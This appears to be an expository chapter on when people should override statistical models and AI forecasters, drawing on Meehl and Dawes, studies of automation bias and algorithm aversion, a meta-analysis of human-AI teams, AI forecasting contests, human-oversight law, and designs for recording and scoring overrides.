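Meehl gave a famous example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, so anyone who knows about the injury should override it.

An expert may mistake an ordinary case for a broken-leg case. Suppose the formula makes 1,000 predictions about cinema trips and gets 900 right. Of the 100 errors, 20 have a visible cause such as a broken leg. An observer who corrects those 20 and changes nothing else will be right 920 times. But if she also overrides the formula in 50 ordinary cases that merely look unusual, and it was right in 45 of them, she corrects 5 more errors but introduces 45 new ones. She finishes with 880 correct predictions, fewer than the formula alone. Overriding yes-or-no predictions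 improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden.

Experts who try to improve on a formula's answer seem to fail more often than they succeed. Dawes and colleagues review studies in which people saw a formula's answer and could adjust it, but did worse than the formula. In one, psychologists had a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis that was right about 70% of the time, and their own judgements were less accurate. In a similar experiment, people tried to name past winners of a baseball award, knowing that 70% of the time the winner was the candidate whose team had finished higher. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often, and both groups did worse than the rule would have done.

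Other researchers have split experts' judgements into the part that a simple weighted sum can reproduce and the remainder, which should contain any insight about exceptions. The remainder was unrelated to accuracy. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tested few kinds of task this way.

Dawes also tested the graduate admissions committee of his own department at the University of Oregon. He had found that a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. The next year he told the committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the formula, then secretly included some who had failed it but had some special strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, another applicant had a comparable strength and better scores. The test shows that the committee's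 supposed exceptions didn't change its decisions, but it didn't measure how well those applicants would have done as students.

People do better than a formula when they have relevant information that it leaves out. In two medical studies, doctors who had examined the patients beat a formula that used only part of the information. The volunteers who forecast German Covid-19 cases may have known about a new lockdown that the models could not take into account. However, modellers can often add the extra facts once people know which ones matter. In one of the medical studies, doctors beat a scoring system for intensive-care patients, but a later version of the system predicted survival better than doctors' judgements.

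Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, objects that these comparisons tested isolated decisions in laboratories, and that attempts to bring such formulas into clinics have generally failed. A doctor who treats a patient for months can correct an early mistake, but a test of one prediction doesn't measure this. The objection about laboratories doesn't apply to the parole study, which followed real decisions, and doctors may have rejected formulas for reasons other than accuracy.

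The rule about being right more than half the time applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If a missed flood does 20 times as much harm as a needless evacuation, an official should override a model's forecast of "no flood" whenever she thinks the chance of a flood is above about 5%. Most of her overrides will then be false alarms even if her judgement is excellent, and colleagues who count only her successes will wrongly think her judgement is poor.

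### Accepting bad advice and abandoning good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

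The opposite mistake is to abandon a good model after seeing it err. In a study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), *Algorithm Aversion*, people used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results. All participants then chose whether their bonus for accuracy would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than people. They apparently forgave their own errors more easily than the model's.

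*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, describes a partial remedy. Many more people were willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and it hardly mattered whether they could change a student's predicted percentile by ten points or by only two. They also forecast more accurately than people without this option, because more of them used the model and the limit kept them close to it. But a two-point limit would also prevent them from correcting a real exception. In the cinema example, they could lower the professor's 90% chance of going to the cinema by only two points, to 88%.

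People trust models both too much and too little, possibly depending on whether they see the models' errors. The business-school forecasters saw their model's mistakes, whereas nobody told the radiologists which suggestions were wrong. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but if it is right, people who use models of rare catastrophes should worry more about automation bias, since they will hardly ever see such a model fail.

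### When people and AI do better together

Combining human judgement with an AI system's could help even if both make mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

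| Comparison | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. A company that reports only that its staff do better with AI may have missed that the AI would have done even better alone.

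The last two rows are probably the most useful, and one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows how such results could arise. It used the same design for several tasks. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When participants classified pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%.

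If the AI's errors and people's errors were independent, both would misjudge about 12% of the hotel reviews (0.27 × 0.45), and someone who always knew which of the two to believe would judge the other 88% correctly. The participants did worse than if they had copied every answer from the AI. On the same assumption, both would misidentify only 5% of the birds, and the participants came close to the achievable 95%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

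Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it state its confidence, made no significant difference to how well combinations of people and AI performed. The type of task mattered more. Combinations performed worse when people chose between fixed options (−0.27) and somewhat better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though this gain could be due to chance.

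These averages combine very different studies of doctors, students and paid online workers, and the results varied enormously. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so the findings are weak evidence about other ways to divide the work. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive, but there were too few to be sure. The experiments are also old by AI standards. As AI systems improve, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel reviews, where people made the AI's answers worse.

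### Language models as forecasters

Language models can already stand in for experts who estimate the inputs to a risk model, and companies now sell them as forecasters. Early trials used them as assistants. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people a language model to use while answering forecasting questions. Those with a strong assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group whose weaker chatbot did not make forecasts. An assistant that the researchers deliberately made overconfident helped about as much. Participants may have gained more from having something to argue with than from the advice, but this is uncertain because one unusual question had a large effect on the results.

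Since then, language models working alone have become competitive with skilled human forecasters. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would pass its wider community of forecasters by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable. This is a weaker claim than proof that they are equal, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference.

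On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Winning so large a contest usually takes some luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for AIs taking three of the top five places, unless a large share of the entrants were AIs. *Telling the Future*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, nevertheless compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict tests against the best humans.

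Betting results suggest the same conclusion but call for even more caution. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on events. Another company, FutureSearch, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. News reports rarely cover people who lost their bets, so a single large return is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general.

AI's main advantage seems to be the amount it can read. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and searched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans to answer another. The system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. Such systems still misapply probability at times, give their own reasoning too much weight and miss connections that other forecasters see.

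Developers can also give an AI forecaster only information from before some past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and try again on the same question. This kind of test is impossible with people, and it quickly gives developers a lot of outcome feedback. But after enough attempts, they may have found instructions that suit only those questions, just as an insurer can fit a model too closely to past losses.

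### From next month's questions to rare catastrophes

Organisations have begun to use these systems for risk as well as trading. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the company Mantic supplies a large American firm with likely scenarios for regulation and has worked for the British government. It is unclear how far success in a contest carries over to such work.

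Forecasting gets harder as the event gets further away, even for the best forecasters. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. But 300 days is still a short time for anyone who plans flood defences. Many questions in forecasting contests can also be partly answered from existing documents, while no such documents exist for the next pandemic.

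Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes the system gave 7%, on the grounds that a vaccine or another remedy would have to overcome a series of obstacles, including more than 200 viruses, a tight budget and people's reluctance to treat a mild illness. The reasoning resembles a fault tree and seems sensible. But nobody can score the forecast before 2040, and one outcome will hardly show whether 7% was better than 3% or 15%.

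When catastrophes are rare, even many forecasts may not show which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten unrelated catastrophes a 1% chance a year, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens in 20 years, each forecaster has made 200 forecasts. The probability of no catastrophe was 13% by the first forecaster's estimates and 82% by the second's, which is moderate evidence for the second. If their estimates had been 0.1% and 0.01%, the probabilities would be 82% and 98%, and the same 20 years would provide almost no evidence about which forecaster was right.

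In 1979, Dawes responded to critics who said that formulas might do worse than experts at predicting important outcomes in the distant future. He replied that the distant future is harder for both to predict, and that nobody had given a reason to expect the accuracy of formulas to fall faster than that of experts. This is a fair reason to keep using a consistent method, but a formula can be more accurate than an expert and still be badly wrong.

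Anyone who ranks measures against a risk also needs conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely a disaster is if they act and how likely it is if they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts the article's author spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, and they were preparing a better test.

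Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an official. Suppose a government buys extra flu vaccine only when its scientists see a dangerous strain coming. Deaths will then be higher in years with extra vaccine, and a forecaster who predicts this will be right. An official who concludes that the vaccine causes deaths will wrongly decide not to buy it. The official needs to know how buying the vaccine would change the number of deaths. A forecasting contest cannot test this if it scores forecasts only against what happened.

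### A legal duty to keep a person in charge

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about automated decisions by requiring human supervision. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, stay aware of automation bias and override the output.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green studied 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, since experiments show that they are bad at telling good advice from bad. The requirement then gives false assurance, because an agency can adopt a faulty system on the grounds that a person will catch its errors, and can blame that person when the errors get through.

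No computer advised the parole board in Pennsylvania, but its decisions show that people with the final say may do little to correct bad advice. The board was ultimately responsible for each decision, and it followed the interviewer's recommendation in 742 of 743 cases. That agreement alone would not prove carelessness if the recommendations were good, but the interviewers' ratings predicted almost nothing, and the board's review did not correct this.

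One reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A prisoner or a patient may want a person who can hear an objection and answer for the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that comparing people who use AI with people working alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Their results contradict the strongest version of Green's claim, because people did improve on AI in tasks where they were already better than it.

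A supervisor who catches only some errors is better than none if the system stays the same, but Green worries that an agency with supervisors will accept a worse system. Suppose an agency without supervisors would insist on a system that is wrong in only 2% of cases. With supervisors, it accepts one that is wrong in 5%, and they catch a fifth of those errors. The public then faces errors in 4% of cases, twice as many as without supervisors.

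Green would keep people in these decisions, but he proposes that an agency should first have to show evidence that the system suits the task and that its supervisors can do their job. Defenders of oversight could accept most of this. It is harder to say what evidence would be enough for a model of rare events, because its supervisors may never face a real failure during their careers.

### Designs for overriding a model

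In one design, people give their own estimate before they see the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people stop and think in *To Trust or to Think*. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were shown the AI's answer and an explanation. But participants liked these designs least, which is a problem for any organisation that wants its staff to keep using one.

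Averaging a person's estimate with a model's also reduces error more if the person makes the estimate before seeing the model's figure. Suppose a model and an engineer both estimate the yearly loss from floods, and each is typically off by $10 million. If their errors are independent, the average of the two is typically off by $7.1 million. If the engineer sees the model's figure first and her errors then have a correlation of 0.8 with the model's, the average is typically off by $9.5 million, only slightly better than the model's estimate alone.

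Averaging works badly when one estimate is much less accurate than the other. If the engineer's own error is typically $30 million and the two errors are independent, a plain average is typically off by $15.8 million, and the agency would do better to use the model alone. Giving her estimate 10% of the weight reduces the error to $9.5 million. To choose the weights, the agency needs past results that show how accurate the engineer and the model each are.

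Another option is to require a written reason for every override. In earlier experiments on simulated flying, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their accuracy, so the requirement may reduce errors by itself. A reviewer can also use the reasons to separate overrides based on a fact the model lacks, like the broken leg or "The backup pump is away for repair", from those that only reweight facts it already has, such as "Earthquakes deserve more weight". Experts have done badly at this reweighting. If the same missing fact keeps coming up, modellers can add it to the model, as they did for intensive-care patients.

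A written reason can also show that a disagreement is about values. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new bullet, and civil rights groups objected. Dawes describes how two researchers split the argument into parts. Policymakers said they cared about how well a bullet stopped an attacker, how badly it injured people and how much it endangered bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these points without discussing policy. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score was both more effective and less harmful than the existing one, and the city council accepted it. A risk agency could divide its work the same way. An engineer who disliked a ranking would then have to say whether she disputed the estimates or the agency's values.

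To find out whether the overrides were right, an organisation has to keep the model's original answer and score it alongside the person's. The written reasons do not show this. Dawes recommended that clinicians likewise record their own predictions in advance, because people remember their successes better than their failures.

Scoring an analyst's overrides takes many cases. An analyst who overrides a model 40 times and is right 24 times may just have been lucky, since someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 13% of the time. If she were right 240 times out of 400, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation. An insurer or a hospital can collect that many cases in a few years.

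A decision can also prevent people from learning whether the prediction behind it was right. If a parole board keeps a prisoner in jail against the formula's advice, nobody learns whether he would have committed another crime. Dawes mentions a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it carelessly and then gets a small tip, which seems to prove him right. An organisation can avoid this by choosing some cases at random and following the model in those whatever the staff think, but only where the stakes are low, which rules out decisions about a reactor.

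When real failures are too rare to measure how well people spot them, an organisation can plant false ones. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags to see whether screeners notice. The researchers who modelled AI-enabled cyberattacks similarly put false probabilities in the figures they sent to a reviewer. A regulator could test reviewers of a reactor's fault tree by deleting a path, or by making two pumps look independent when they share a power supply, and then counting how many reviewers object. Such a test measures only whether people notice the kinds of errors its designer has thought of, so it would not have shown whether anyone at Fukushima could have noticed that tsunamis were missing from the analysis unless the designer had already considered them.
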